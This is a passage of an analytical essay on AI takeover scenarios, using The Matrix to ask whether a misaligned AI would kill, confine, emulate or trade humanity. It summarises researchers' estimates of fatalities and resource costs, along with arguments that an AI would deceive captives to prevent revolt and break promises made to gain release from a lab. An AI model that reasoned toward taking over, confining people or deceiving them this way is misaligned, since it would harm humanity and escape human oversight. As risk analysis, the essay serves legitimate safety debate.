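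The people alive today would be useful mainly for checking that the simulated humans behaved like real ones, and the AI would need only a sample for that. By the formula above, 10,000 people chosen at random would show how common a habit is to within about half a percentage point, whether the population was eight million or eight billion. Once the simulations were accurate enough, the AI could do without the sample too.

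### Foreseeing aliens

For his survey of responses to dangerous AI, Kaj Sotala asked a forum for arguments that AIs will need people. One participant in the thread, *wanted the ais will need humans arguments*, answered that a wide range of superintelligences would preserve their history and simulate it, studying their origins to learn what kinds of aliens they might meet.

An AI could have a reason to study humans even if it didn't care about them. An AI that wanted only to collect gold atoms could lose everything to a stronger civilisation from another star, so it would have a reason to learn how such civilisations think. Humans are the only known example of a species that developed advanced technology, and their history would be hard to recover once lost.

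Keeping humans for this purpose would also take very little of an advanced AI's resources. Eight billion pods at 300 watts each would use less than a hundred-trillionth of the sun's output. An AI that controlled the solar system might consider even a slight improvement in its defences worth that much energy.

But the same energy could be used for other research into aliens, so studying humans would have to be the best use of it. An AI could study other AIs, which are probably closer to what it would meet, since a civilisation able to cross interstellar space might well have built AI. It could examine how intelligence evolved in crows, octopuses and apes, or design new species and observe how their societies develop. Many things changed at once in human history, but a designed experiment could isolate a single cause. To learn whether living in groups makes a species more warlike, the AI could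 create two species that differed only in whether they lived in groups.

Each additional study of humans would also teach the AI less than the last. In the example of the simulated histories, the ten-thousandth run reduces the error by about a thousandth as much as the hundredth did. An AI might still think the last few insights worth having if a mistake about aliens could be fatal. But it would want to spread its effort over many possible species, so most of the minds it simulated might not be human.

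An archive would be enough to preserve the evidence. One participant in the thread observed that storing much of humanity, or at least detailed scans and blueprints, seems to require few resources compared with those of the solar system. An AI that wasn't sure what it might later want to know about people would have a good reason to make such an archive, and could wait until it had a question before simulating anyone.

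### Humans as a system too complex to copy

*AI Needs Us?* argues that an AI seeking as much knowledge as possible would have to preserve humanity because no model could replace it. The essay compares a model of humanity to a map, which always leaves out something about the territory.

The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly the whole list. *AI Needs Us?* suggests that a complete record of a human life may be like the coin flips, with no description much shorter than itself. Human society may also be computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to learn what it will do is to let it run step by step.

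Small errors make prediction harder still. The essay cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and that predicting the fifty-sixth requires accounting for every particle in the universe.

These limits on exact prediction are real, but they don't show that predicting humans exactly is worth much. High complexity is easy to find. A lump of radioactive metal produces incompressible data for thousands of years, and an AI has no reason to record all of it. One reader of the essay similarly argued that an AI that had to learn everything it could would take people apart to build more computers for calculating pi, since the only way to learn further digits is to compute them.

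An AI also doesn't need to predict every detail. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but they know that July will be warmer than January. The essay replies that rare events, such as an unexpected invention, can make general predictions wrong. That is a good reason to watch people who are free to invent things and use them, but after an AI takeover, an invention would matter only if the AI allowed it to.

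Even if the argument succeeded, it would favor leaving people in the real world, with its real weather, diseases and physics. If no model can replace that world, the AI has reason not to put people in a simulation, which would replace most of it with a model. Another reader imagined a compromise in which thousands of real planets hold real people under a false sky. That would preserve more of the original, but each experiment would need a planet and take as long as the history it was testing.

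The essay also mentions the "simming problem" from Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. To get useful answers about a society, Banks's machines sometimes have to simulate its members so accurately that they become living beings, and then switching off the simulation amounts to genocide. This is what Bostrom calls mind crime. Banks's machines have scruples about it, but an AI without scruples would switch the simulation off.

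### A curious AI

An AI might also study people out of curiosity alone. When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI would probably favour humanity, because a world with humans is more interesting than one without them, and Earth is more interesting than Mars.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists are curious about fruit flies too, which "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity happy and use the other half as a control group. It might keep people in tanks and prod them to see what happens. Alexander adds that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats, but after seeing the results they went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long a rat swims before it drowns.

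Being useful for research would not ensure that people were treated well, just as laying eggs does not ensure that hens are. For example, an AI that studied how societies collapse would have to let some collapse, and the people in them might have short and unpleasant lives.

Alexander expects a maximally curious AI to scan everyone, destroy the originals and run many crude simulations, with perhaps a few detailed ones. People in the crude ones might resemble the citizens of the computer game *SimCity*, who are little more than preferences about traffic. Eventually the AI would move on to other possible minds and then to physics, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. Although the details are partly a joke, the order is plausible because a curious agent has less reason to study something as it learns more about it.

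It is also hard to know what a "curious" AI would be curious about. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and several different goals could produce that behaviour. Alexander gives the example of an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It might explore during training, but later empty the solar system so that nothing was left to be uncertain about.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire for truth. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* adds that truths are very easy to produce. An AI that simply wanted more of them could generate arithmetic equations forever.

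A curious AI would keep people permanently only if it never lost interest in those particular people, and that kind of interest is closer to affection than to curiosity.

### Would mature civilisations lose interest?

The knowledge motive also affects Bostrom's simulation argument, which is about whether we already live in a simulation. He argues that at least one of three statements is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilisations run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

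Bostrom derives this by counting people. Let f<sub>P</sub> be the share of civilisations at our level that reach maturity, f<sub>I</sub> the share of those interested in running such simulations, and N the average number of complete histories that an interested civilisation runs. For every original history there are then f<sub>P</sub> × f<sub>I</sub> × N simulated ones, on average. If each history contains about the same number of people, the share of people who live in simulations is:

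f<sub>sim</sub> = (f<sub>P</sub> × f<sub>I</sub> × N) / (f<sub>P</sub> × f<sub>I</sub> × N + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred matures, one in a thousand of those is interested in simulating histories, and each of these runs a billion. There are then 10,000 simulated histories for each original one, and 99.99% of people are in simulations. With numbers like these, the second statement can be true only if interest is extremely rare.

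Bostrom suggests that a mature civilisation might have little interest in simulating humans, because the scientific value could be negligible. Its members might also get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating their brains directly, or reject the simulations on ethical grounds. But he notes that for such simulations to be rare, nearly every wealthy individual in nearly every mature civilisation would have to lose interest or be prevented from running them.

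An AI takeover removes part of this difficulty. If one AI controls a civilisation's resources, there may be no independent artists, tourists or eccentric billionaires left to run simulations as a hobby, so only the AI would have to lack the motive.

The argument about aliens supports the opposite conclusion. If simulated histories helped with nearly any goal, AIs with very different goals would run some of them, and even a modest number would be enough to outnumber the original histories. If one civilisation in ten matured, half of those were interested and each interested civilisation ran only 10,000 histories before it had learned enough, there would be 500 simulated histories for every original. Diminishing returns limit the number of simulations without bringing it near zero.

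The number of those simulations that contain conscious people may matter most. Bostrom's formula counts only conscious people, so a history full of behavioural models without experience adds nothing to it. An AI fascinated by the past could run a billion such crude histories, and the second statement would still be true. Very short simulations, like the guard's minute in the corridor, would also barely change the result unless there were an enormous number of them. Bostrom calculates that simulations of a single person's life would have to outnumber complete histories by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in single-life simulations.

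## Containment: killing people, leaving them alone or confining them

An AI that had no use for people might still regard them as a danger. After a takeover, people could sabotage power lines, fire any weapons the AI had missed or, most seriously, build a second AI to fight the first. Morpheus says the machines built the Matrix for "control", and this motive explains better than most why the captives don't know where they are, since people who think they are free have no reason to rebel.

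But an AI that confines people also needs a reason to keep them alive. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a misaligned AI would have one, and much of the argument is about how few resources it would give up by sparing people.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, considers an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people. He thinks it would kill them as a by-product of collecting energy. It could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) or take the Sun apart for fuel. The Earth would then freeze even if the AI never touched it. The Sun is an obvious target because it is only eight light-minutes away and, according to *On Eating the Sun* (2025), contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth.

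Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that an AI with a whole solar system wouldn't leave the Earth its light, as some people hope, merely because the planet receives only 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send $77 to anyone who asks, but he won't, because being rich doesn't give him a reason to pay for something he doesn't want.

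The AI could also lose more sunlight than Yudkowsky estimates. He assumes that the gap in the collectors follows the Earth around the Sun. A rigid shell with a permanent opening along the Earth's whole orbit would lose almost 100,000 times as much light.

Yudkowsky adds that a small fraction of the sunlight reaching the Earth would power every human body. The fraction is about 1/200,000, so an AI that wanted both the people and the sunlight could use nearly all of the light if it moved the people indoors.

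An AI could also use the Earth's rock and metal, which make up about half of the total in the four inner planets, and burn its living things as fuel. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on it, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. The figure is roughly right for land. All living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release some 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules. That would supply humanity's present energy use for about thirty years, but the Sun gives off as much in 50 millionths of a second.

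Soares replies to such comparisons that the AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, and will take both if the biosphere yields more energy than is needed to collect it. Having the extra energy early might even let its spacecraft reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range as the universe expands.

Soares gives security as a separate reason for an AI to kill people. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to watch them all while they tried to defeat the surveillance.

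### How little it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, replied to Soares in a comment. He thinks the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people is closer to 50% than to 99%. He guesses that killing everyone would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources.

Most of that gain comes from speed. Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth would probably ruin the climate long before a Dyson sphere blocked the Sun. An industry that started at humanity's present 20 terawatts and doubled every year would, after thirteen years, give off more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. That would warm the planet by at least 50 °C. To keep the Earth habitable, the AI would have to build more slowly or build elsewhere, and Christiano guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

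He thinks security would take even fewer resources. In his view, a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter suggests several superintelligent guards for every person, and argues that they would use little energy compared with the person's own metabolism. If a guard ran on 20 watts, as a human brain does, five guards would use as much as the person's body. A guard that ran on 2026 chips might need a kilowatt or more. At one kilowatt each, two guards for each of eight billion people would use about 4 × 10<sup>−14</sup> of the Sun's output.

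If sparing people takes so few resources, even a very weak preference for having them alive or dead could decide whether the AI spares them. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on minor concerns.

He doesn't conclude that people would be safe. If several AIs were at war, a lead of a few days could decide the winner, so an AI that delayed for the sake of humans might lose. A weak AI might kill many people because it had no safer way to take over. An AI might also have a particular use for the Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre.

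Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved substitute rather than keep the originals. He doesn't rule out humanity getting a small future on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer", which is close to the emulated version of the Matrix scenario. But in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the supplement to their book, he and Yudkowsky describe survival as a niche scenario. They expect an AI to consume the Earth for its resources.

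### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives more detailed numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. All his figures are conditional on misaligned AIs having taken effectively all power.

Greenblatt compares three ways to spare people. Preserving the Earth would use the most resources, though probably less than a billionth of what the AIs could ever reach. Keeping people in shelters while industry destroyed the world outside would use less. Emulating them might use only about a trillionth.

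In every case, the main drawback for the AIs is delay. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the AIs by less than a month, and that leaving the Earth intact would probably delay them by less than a year and almost certainly by less than three. Emulation would also delay the AIs, because they would have to gather and scan people before AI industry killed them.

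He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because they cared slightly or because someone else would pay them. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be impatient, so that even a month seemed very expensive. They might be competing with one another and unable to agree on a pause. Or they might never get round to something that mattered so little to them, as often happens with people and organisations. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and saves most people from industrial expansion. After some adjustments, mainly for the chance of a much stronger motive, he arrives at these estimates:

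| Cause of death | Mass death | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| All causes together | About 50% of people die on average | About 25% |

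Greenblatt's averages include every outcome he considers possible, weighted by its probability. They don't mean he expects an AI to kill half of humanity and spare the rest.

If an AI emulates people without their consent, he counts them as dead unless they would accept it after thinking it over. Most victims of an emulated Matrix would therefore count as deaths in his figures, while people kept in pods could count as survivors. His figures can't show how likely either kind of Matrix is.

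Greenblatt has changed his estimates in both directions. In a 2023 comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He later cut this to about 20%. In the comments on his 2025 notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to 35%. He also put the chance of something like extinction at 25%, partly because he was less sure what should count as extinction.

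### Objections to the estimates

One reader of Greenblatt's notes objects that caring slightly about something doesn't lead anyone to spend a little on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, not one apple for every hundred peaches. Likewise, an AI could prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, but still prefer another galaxy to either. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) estimates that colonists from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies, so a billionth of the total is about four galaxies.

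Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a tiny fraction of its resources, however large an amount that turned out to be. He says people have something like it, since most would not kill everyone on an inhabited alien planet for its resources. Nobody knows which kind of caring an AI would have, and the estimate depends heavily on this.

Other readers think Greenblatt underestimates how many people an AI would kill during a takeover. They argue that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to fear a counterattack, and could remove the danger with an engineered virus once it had enough robots. Greenblatt compares a takeover to a coup, which usually kills a small part of the population. The comparison is weak, because the leader of a coup wants subjects to rule and trading partners abroad, and an AI may want neither. His second argument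 is better. Early killings could provoke a stronger response, and the AI might gain power more safely by waiting.

In 2026 one critic argued that an AI takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and put the average death toll at about 89% of people. If the oceans started to boil, people would fight back. An AI that cared too little to prevent deaths from the boiling oceans would probably not care enough to tolerate a rebellion, so it would kill the remaining people. The critic also expects human defences to fail all at once, since armies, hospitals and power grids protect people until those systems collapse.

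The point about rebellion matters most for the Matrix scenario. If resistance would force the AI to kill people and it preferred not to, it would have a reason to prevent resistance, which it could do by deceiving them.

### Six ways to deal with people

The table compares the main options for an AI that controls the world. The energy figures are for eight billion people with 2020s technology. The figure for a guarded reserve assumes that food grows under lamps and that people otherwise use as much energy as they do now.

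| Option | Cost to the AI | Remaining risk | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone | Little energy, but the loss of anything people might later be worth | Survivors, or retaliation if the attack fails | Robots that can replace human workers |
| Ignoring people | The Earth's sunlight and rock, and perhaps a year's delay | A rival AI | Nothing |
| Disarming and watching them | The same, plus guards | Plots that the guards miss | Control of weapons and advanced chips |
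| A guarded reserve | About 60 terawatts, and perhaps a month's delay | Revolt by people who know they are captives | Sealed shelters, food, air and cooling |
| Pod version | About 2.4 terawatts | People who discover the truth, and faults in the pods | A brain link that lasts a lifetime |
| Emulated version | 0.56 to 560 terawatts on Bostrom's estimates | Emulations that gain access to the AI's own systems | Whole-brain scanning and working emulations |

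Ignoring people is the riskiest option, but disarming them would take much less than the total surveillance Soares pictures. Training a leading AI currently takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories. An AI that shut those factories and confiscated the chips would remove most of the danger of a rival without confining anyone. The AI would still need some guards, because people might find a way to build a rival with less computing power.

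A reserve would leave more than 99.9% of the Earth's surface to the AI. At the density of Macau, eight billion people would fit into about 400,000 square kilometres, an area slightly smaller than California. If each person instead needed a pod that took up three cubic metres with its machinery, all the pods would fit into a cube less than three kilometres on a side, but this would free less than another 0.1% of the surface.

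Even 60 terawatts is less than a trillionth of the Sun's output, so a mature AI would save almost nothing by switching from a reserve to pods. Emulation could take more energy than sparing the planet. Eight billion emulations, at the 70 megawatts per person needed for a moderately detailed brain model, would use three times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Better computers would reduce that, but by the time the AI had them, it would probably have plenty of energy.

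### Whether the prisoners need a simulation

An AI that is indifferent to people would do best to kill them. Leaving them alone or confining them would each use resources, carry some risk and give the AI nothing it wants.

An AI with a slight reason to spare people would probably keep them in a reserve rather than a simulation. Building shelters would delay the AI much less than connecting everyone to a simulation, and it wouldn't have to learn to control a brain first. A million robot surgeons, each doing one operation an hour around the clock, would need eleven months to fit eight billion people with implants. The AI could put people in shelters first and operate later, but once they were sheltered it would have little reason to bother. Greenblatt thinks that within a few decades the AIs could give humanity an entire star with negligible loss to themselves.

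If the AI scanned people instead, it could store the scans without running them. A stored scan can't plan a revolt, so this would contain people better than any prison. Permanent sedation would also work. Containment therefore doesn't require anyone's mind to be running.

Greenblatt expects that an AI would run some of its emulations even if it had only a weak motive, because running them would take very few resources on a cosmic scale. The emulated people would need surroundings, but the AI would not have to deceive them, because it would control their world completely whether or not they knew it.

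The Matrix scenario needs an AI that cares enough about humans to keep them conscious but not enough to leave them free. This middle position is precarious. One reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* observes that an AI that cared slightly less might let humans die out, and one that cared slightly more might give them some real power.

A simulation is the best choice only in the unusual case where the AI has a rule against killing that also forbids permanent sedation and storage, and it needs the land or materials that a reserve would take up. It would then have to keep conscious people in as little space as possible. A mature AI with the whole solar system would rarely be that short of land or materials, but one stuck on a ruined planet might be.

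The AI might also need to keep people from knowing that they were captives. If it only feared an attack, it could confine them securely without hiding it, as most prisons do. Secrecy would matter more if the AI had to keep everyone alive and many people would rather die than live as prisoners. It could force-feed hunger strikers and guard people against suicide, but hiding their captivity from them might be easier.

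Even then, the AI could tell a simpler lie, such as telling people in a sealed city that a war had poisoned the land outside and that the machines were protecting them. This would hide their captivity without brain implants or a simulated planet. The full Matrix scenario makes the most sense when the AI has to keep people conscious but unaware of their captivity and has no room for a real city.

### A law that everyone must have a purpose

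In *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, David A. Wheeler, who writes about software security, accepts that people are a poor source of power. He suggests that the machines use people anyway because this lets them obey their own law without committing genocide.

Wheeler takes the law from *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), in which Neo meets a program called Rama-Kandra, who has smuggled out his daughter Sati because the machines delete any program that has no purpose. Wheeler thinks the law exists to save resources. Programs don't grow old and can copy themselves easily, so without a limit they would use up all the power. He guesses that the machines adopted the law soon after they founded their own country, which *The Animatrix* calls 01.

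When the machines conquered humanity, the law would have applied to people too, and would have required the machines to kill the billions who had no purpose in a machine society. Wheeler thinks many machines would have refused, because some people had surrendered, others may have fought on the machines' side, and the first machines probably had rules against killing humans. Any group that tried to exterminate humanity would have risked a civil war.

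Power generation solved the problem by giving everyone a legal purpose, because it required only a living body. The pods also served as a prison, and the simulation kept the humans from realising they were in one. This gave security to the machines that feared humans and preserved the species for those that liked them. Wheeler compares the arrangement to a legal fiction, in which a court treats something as true in order to reach an acceptable result. It would also explain why the machines bother with human bodies when they have "a form of fusion" and, he thinks, could almost certainly run on that alone.

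Wheeler's explanation answers the four questions better than Morpheus's does. The machines need to keep the peace among themselves, and no other source of power would give the surviving humans a purpose. A stored scan wouldn't work because it produces no heat, so it would have no purpose under the law. The law alone would allow permanent sedation, since a sedated body is still warm, but the machines that liked humans might have objected. Agent Smith recalls a failed perfect world, which suggests that some machines wanted their captives to be happy.

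The weakness in this argument is that if the machines only needed a legal fiction, they could have picked a purpose for people that took fewer resources, such as making each person a living historical record in an underground city. Wheeler's partial answer is that the machines may have started using people for power in an emergency during the war, after humans darkened the sky, and that societies often keep arrangements they would never choose if they were starting over.

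His explanation also requires several AIs that disagree and have to compromise. A single AI in control of the world would have no civil war to fear and could change its own laws. It might still have a rule against killing from its training, but its makers would probably have trained it not to imprison or deceive people as well. An AI that kept only the rule against killing is possible, but nobody has given a reason to expect one.

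### The Matrix as a wildlife preserve

Screen Rant describes a Reddit fan theory that the Matrix is a wildlife preserve, built because the machines want to save humanity from extinction and perhaps learn from the human brain. In this version, Morpheus is wrong that the machines use humans for power, just as he greatly underestimates the time since the war, which is more than 600 years. The Architect may also have lied to Neo. According to *The Animatrix*, the machines did not start the war, and apart from Agent Smith they show little hatred of humans.

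The theory explains why the machines keep people alive and why they don't release them. People who were willing to darken the sky might do something just as destructive again. The theory also explains the simulation, because the war has ruined the natural habitat and a preserve has to provide some substitute.

But a preserve doesn't need billions of inhabitants. Conservation biologists generally think a few thousand animals can be enough to keep a species going, and machines that could build endless fields of pods could build an underground town for that many people. Humans already live underground in Zion. If the machines wanted to preserve humanity, they could have protected Zion, but they attack it instead.

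As Screen Rant notes, the power shortage in *The Matrix Resurrections* also counts against the theory.

### A prison that leaks

The machines' prison is not very secure. According to the Architect, about 99% of people accept the simulation if they have a choice, even when they are barely aware of choosing. If the Matrix held eight billion people, the other 1% would be 80 million. The Architect admits that these people would be a growing danger if the machines left them alone.

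The machines therefore have to police the simulation constantly. Agents hunt the rebels and can take over the body of anyone still connected. People escape anyway, and their descendants build up Zion until the machines destroy it. The Architect tells Neo that the machines have already destroyed it five times. A reserve without computers or weapons would also have rebels, but they couldn't enter the machines' software through a telephone line, as the film's rebels do.

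Keeping people in a simulation exposed the machines to a danger that locked buildings would not have. Their most dangerous enemy is Agent Smith, one of their own guards. By the third film, he has broken free of their control and copied himself into almost everyone in the Matrix. He becomes such a threat that the machines agree to a truce with Zion in return for Neo's help against him.

A real AI that used a simulation to prevent people from building a rival would face a similar danger. Simulated computers have to work, or people will notice, so people could eventually build an AI inside the simulation. This rival would be a real program running on the first AI's hardware. The first AI could sabotage their research or keep resetting the world to 1999, but it would then have to monitor their computers as closely as it would have outside the simulation.

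## Trade and threats: human minds as bargaining assets

An AI that had no use for people and did not fear them might still keep them because someone else might value them, much as a pawnbroker keeps wedding rings he will never wear because their owners may come back. That other party might offer something to get the people back, or give something up to prevent harm to them.

The objection that an AI could use something more efficient than humans doesn't apply here, because a buyer who wants humans won't accept a substitute. But the AI needs a buyer who cares about humans, has something the AI wants, and makes the trade depend on what the AI does with the humans. If the buyer would hand over what the AI wants anyway, or could never find out what the AI did, the AI gains nothing by keeping humans.

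### Trading with the humans themselves

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that we don't trade with ants. In 2023 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, concluded that people would gain a lot from trading with ants if they could. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers. By her estimate, a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so a colony might work for $5 worth of sugar, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Meat ants take around three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, or 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

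Grace thinks the main obstacle to trading with ants is that people can't tell them what they want or promise them anything in return. If they could, even a simple deal would help both sides, such as a plate of honey in the garden for ants that agree to leave the house. An AI, by contrast, could tell us what it wants.

Being able to talk doesn't lead to trade when one side can take what it wants. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, but still took their labor by force. Beekeepers take honey and leave cheap syrup in its place, and they would probably do the same if bees could talk.

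Soares argues that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He points out that the number of horses fell sharply after cars replaced them, and that most of those left are kept because people like them.

Economists might answer that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 chips or 100 shirts in an hour, while a person can make one shirt and no chips. The AI could make ten chips in the time it takes to make one shirt, so it gains by buying the person's shirt for five chips. This principle, called comparative advantage, assumes that both parties keep their land and food whatever happens. Horses had a comparative advantage in something too, but their work came to be worth less than their hay. An AI that could take a person's food and land would compare her shirts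 with whatever a machine could make from the same resources.

Humans can offer an AI one thing it could not make from their atoms, which is their cooperation before it takes over. An AI in a laboratory could promise them half the galaxies it reached if they let it out. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the AI would have no practical reason to keep such a promise, because nobody can punish a superintelligence for breaking it. For the bargain to work, people would have to see from the AI's inner workings whether it would keep its promise, and release it only if it would. Soares thinks that anyone who understood an AI that well could build a friendly one instead.

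None of these deals leads to a Matrix, because an AI can't bargain with people who don't know it exists.

### Selling scans to aliens

Soares thinks an AI that wanted only paperclips might scan human brains and keep the scans, in case it later met aliens who would give it paperclips for them. Friendly aliens might then run the scans in a small part of their territory. He adds that if humans built a friendly AI and met an AI that had killed its makers, they might do the same for those makers. But he doesn't count this as a deal between humanity and the AI, because the people in the scans would owe their survival to the aliens' competence and compassion.

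The AI might have to wait a long time before it meets aliens to trade with. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) reasons that the nearest expansionist aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since Earth would already have been conquered if such civilisations were more common. If the AI and the aliens spread towards each other at close to the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years.

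A stored scan can last fifty million years if the AI recopies it from time to time. People in pods would go through about two million generations in that time, and the aliens might no longer recognise them as human. Fifty million years ago, our ancestors were small primates that lived in trees.

The aliens would also need a way to tell real scans from forgeries. An AI that could emulate brains could invent eight billion plausible people, perhaps more easily than it could scan the real ones. Aliens who had picked up old television broadcasts from Earth could check some of the scans against them, so an AI with good records would have an advantage. Keeping people awake wouldn't prove they were real, because the AI could have invented those people too.

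The alien buyers might not be kind. They could want human minds for research or entertainment, and the AI would sell to whoever offered the most. If the buyers enjoyed watching daily life in 1999, they, rather than the AI, might run the scanned minds in a simulation like the one in The Matrix.

Some people hope that an AI would also treat humans well to show aliens that it was trustworthy. Soares doubts that many aliens would refuse to deal with an AI merely because it had exploited creatures too naive to bargain properly. He also thinks trade with those who did refuse would probably be worth less than the half of the universe the AI had kept. This is a good argument against expecting half the universe, but a weaker one against expecting one planet or a box of scans, since trade with even a few such aliens could easily be worth more to the AI than those.

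### What a small chance of payment can buy

An AI should keep humans for sale if the probability of payment, p, multiplied by the payment, V, is greater than the cost, C:

pV > C

The table shows a worked example. All its assumptions are invented except the pods' power use, which is the earlier figure of 2.4 terawatts for eight billion people.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a buyer ever appears | One in a billion | Invented |
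| Payment for the human race | 10<sup>34</sup> joules, about ten months of the Sun's output | Invented |
| Expected payment | 10<sup>25</sup> joules | The first row times the second |
| Scanning everyone and storing the scans for 50 million years | 10<sup>22</sup> joules | Invented |
| Running eight billion pods for 50 million years | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> joules | 2.4 terawatts for the whole period |

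On these numbers, storage costs a thousandth of the expected payment, and pods cost 400 times the expected payment. Storage would break even with a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a buyer, but pods would need a chance of one in 2.5 million. Emulations would break even only if each ran on less than a watt, which an advanced AI might achieve.

But a better chance of payment wouldn't be enough to make the AI run anyone. Even if it were certain to find a buyer, it would do better to store the scans if he would pay the same for them. It should run people only if this raises the payment by more than it raises the cost:

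p × (V<sub>running</sub> − V<sub>stored</sub>) > C<sub>running</sub> − C<sub>stored</sub>

The example leaves out delay, which could easily be the AI's largest loss. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that every year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach. If scanning everyone delayed the AI by a month, it would lose a quarter of a galaxy on average, or tens of billions of stars, which is far more than the hypothetical payment in the example. The AI could avoid most of the delay by preserving the brains of people who were easy to reach and scanning them later. A few thousand scans might sell for nearly as much as scans of all eight billion people.

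### Trade without contact

An AI might keep humans for the sake of an agent it could never meet, as part of an acausal trade. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. Pablo, MichaelA and Gertler (2020) call it "speculative" in a reference entry on the subject.

The simplest case involves two copies of the same program in separate rooms. Each can press a button that takes $1 from its own account and puts $3 into the other's. Under causal decision theory, which considers only what an action brings about, neither copy should press, because pressing loses $1 and can't affect whether the other copy presses. But the copies have the same code, so they will make the same choice, and each gains $2 if both press and nothing if neither does.

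An agent that follows updateless decision theory treats its choice as the output of its code wherever that code is running, so it presses the button. The wiki page *Acausal trade* describes acausal trade as a special case of this theory.

The agents don't have to be copies. Two different agents could trade in four steps:

1. Each works out that agents like the other probably exist.
2. Each works out what the other wants and what it could supply.
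3. Each predicts whether the other would do its part for a partner that did the same. According to *Acausal trade*, it might know the other's source code, know that they think alike, or be able to simulate the other.
4. Each does its part if it expects the other to do so, and neither sees the result.

The AI could trade with humans who survived elsewhere. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, and in some of them people may have built a friendly AI. Those people could make paperclips for the AI that took over in our branch, provided it was the kind of AI that would spare its humans.

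Soares warns that this has nothing to do with kindness. Such an agent would exploit a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing whatever the agent does. If the humans in the other branches would make the paperclips regardless, the AI has no reason to spare anyone.

He also suspects that branches in which humanity succeeds may be extremely rare. In one of his examples, humanity is 75 coin tosses away from success, which makes the odds about one in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. An AI from Earth might reach four billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, or 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> stars. If the survivors offered all of them, the offer would be worth an average of only a hundredth of a star to the AI.

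Matolcsi replies that a civilisation that split off from ours 200 years ago could make the same offer, and that its odds may have been much better than ours are today.

A contributor to the forum thread *Who's afraid of acausal trades* raises the more basic problem that the partners would know only what they could deduce about each other from their general picture of the universe. The AI would therefore have to consider a huge number of possible partners, many of whom would want something other than living humans. Anyone who wanted humans spared would have to offer the AI more than those partners did.

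### Insurance against being simulated

Matolcsi prefers a version in which the AI only has to wonder whether somebody is watching it, without having to picture a partner in another branch. He traces this idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed it under the name "anthropic capture".

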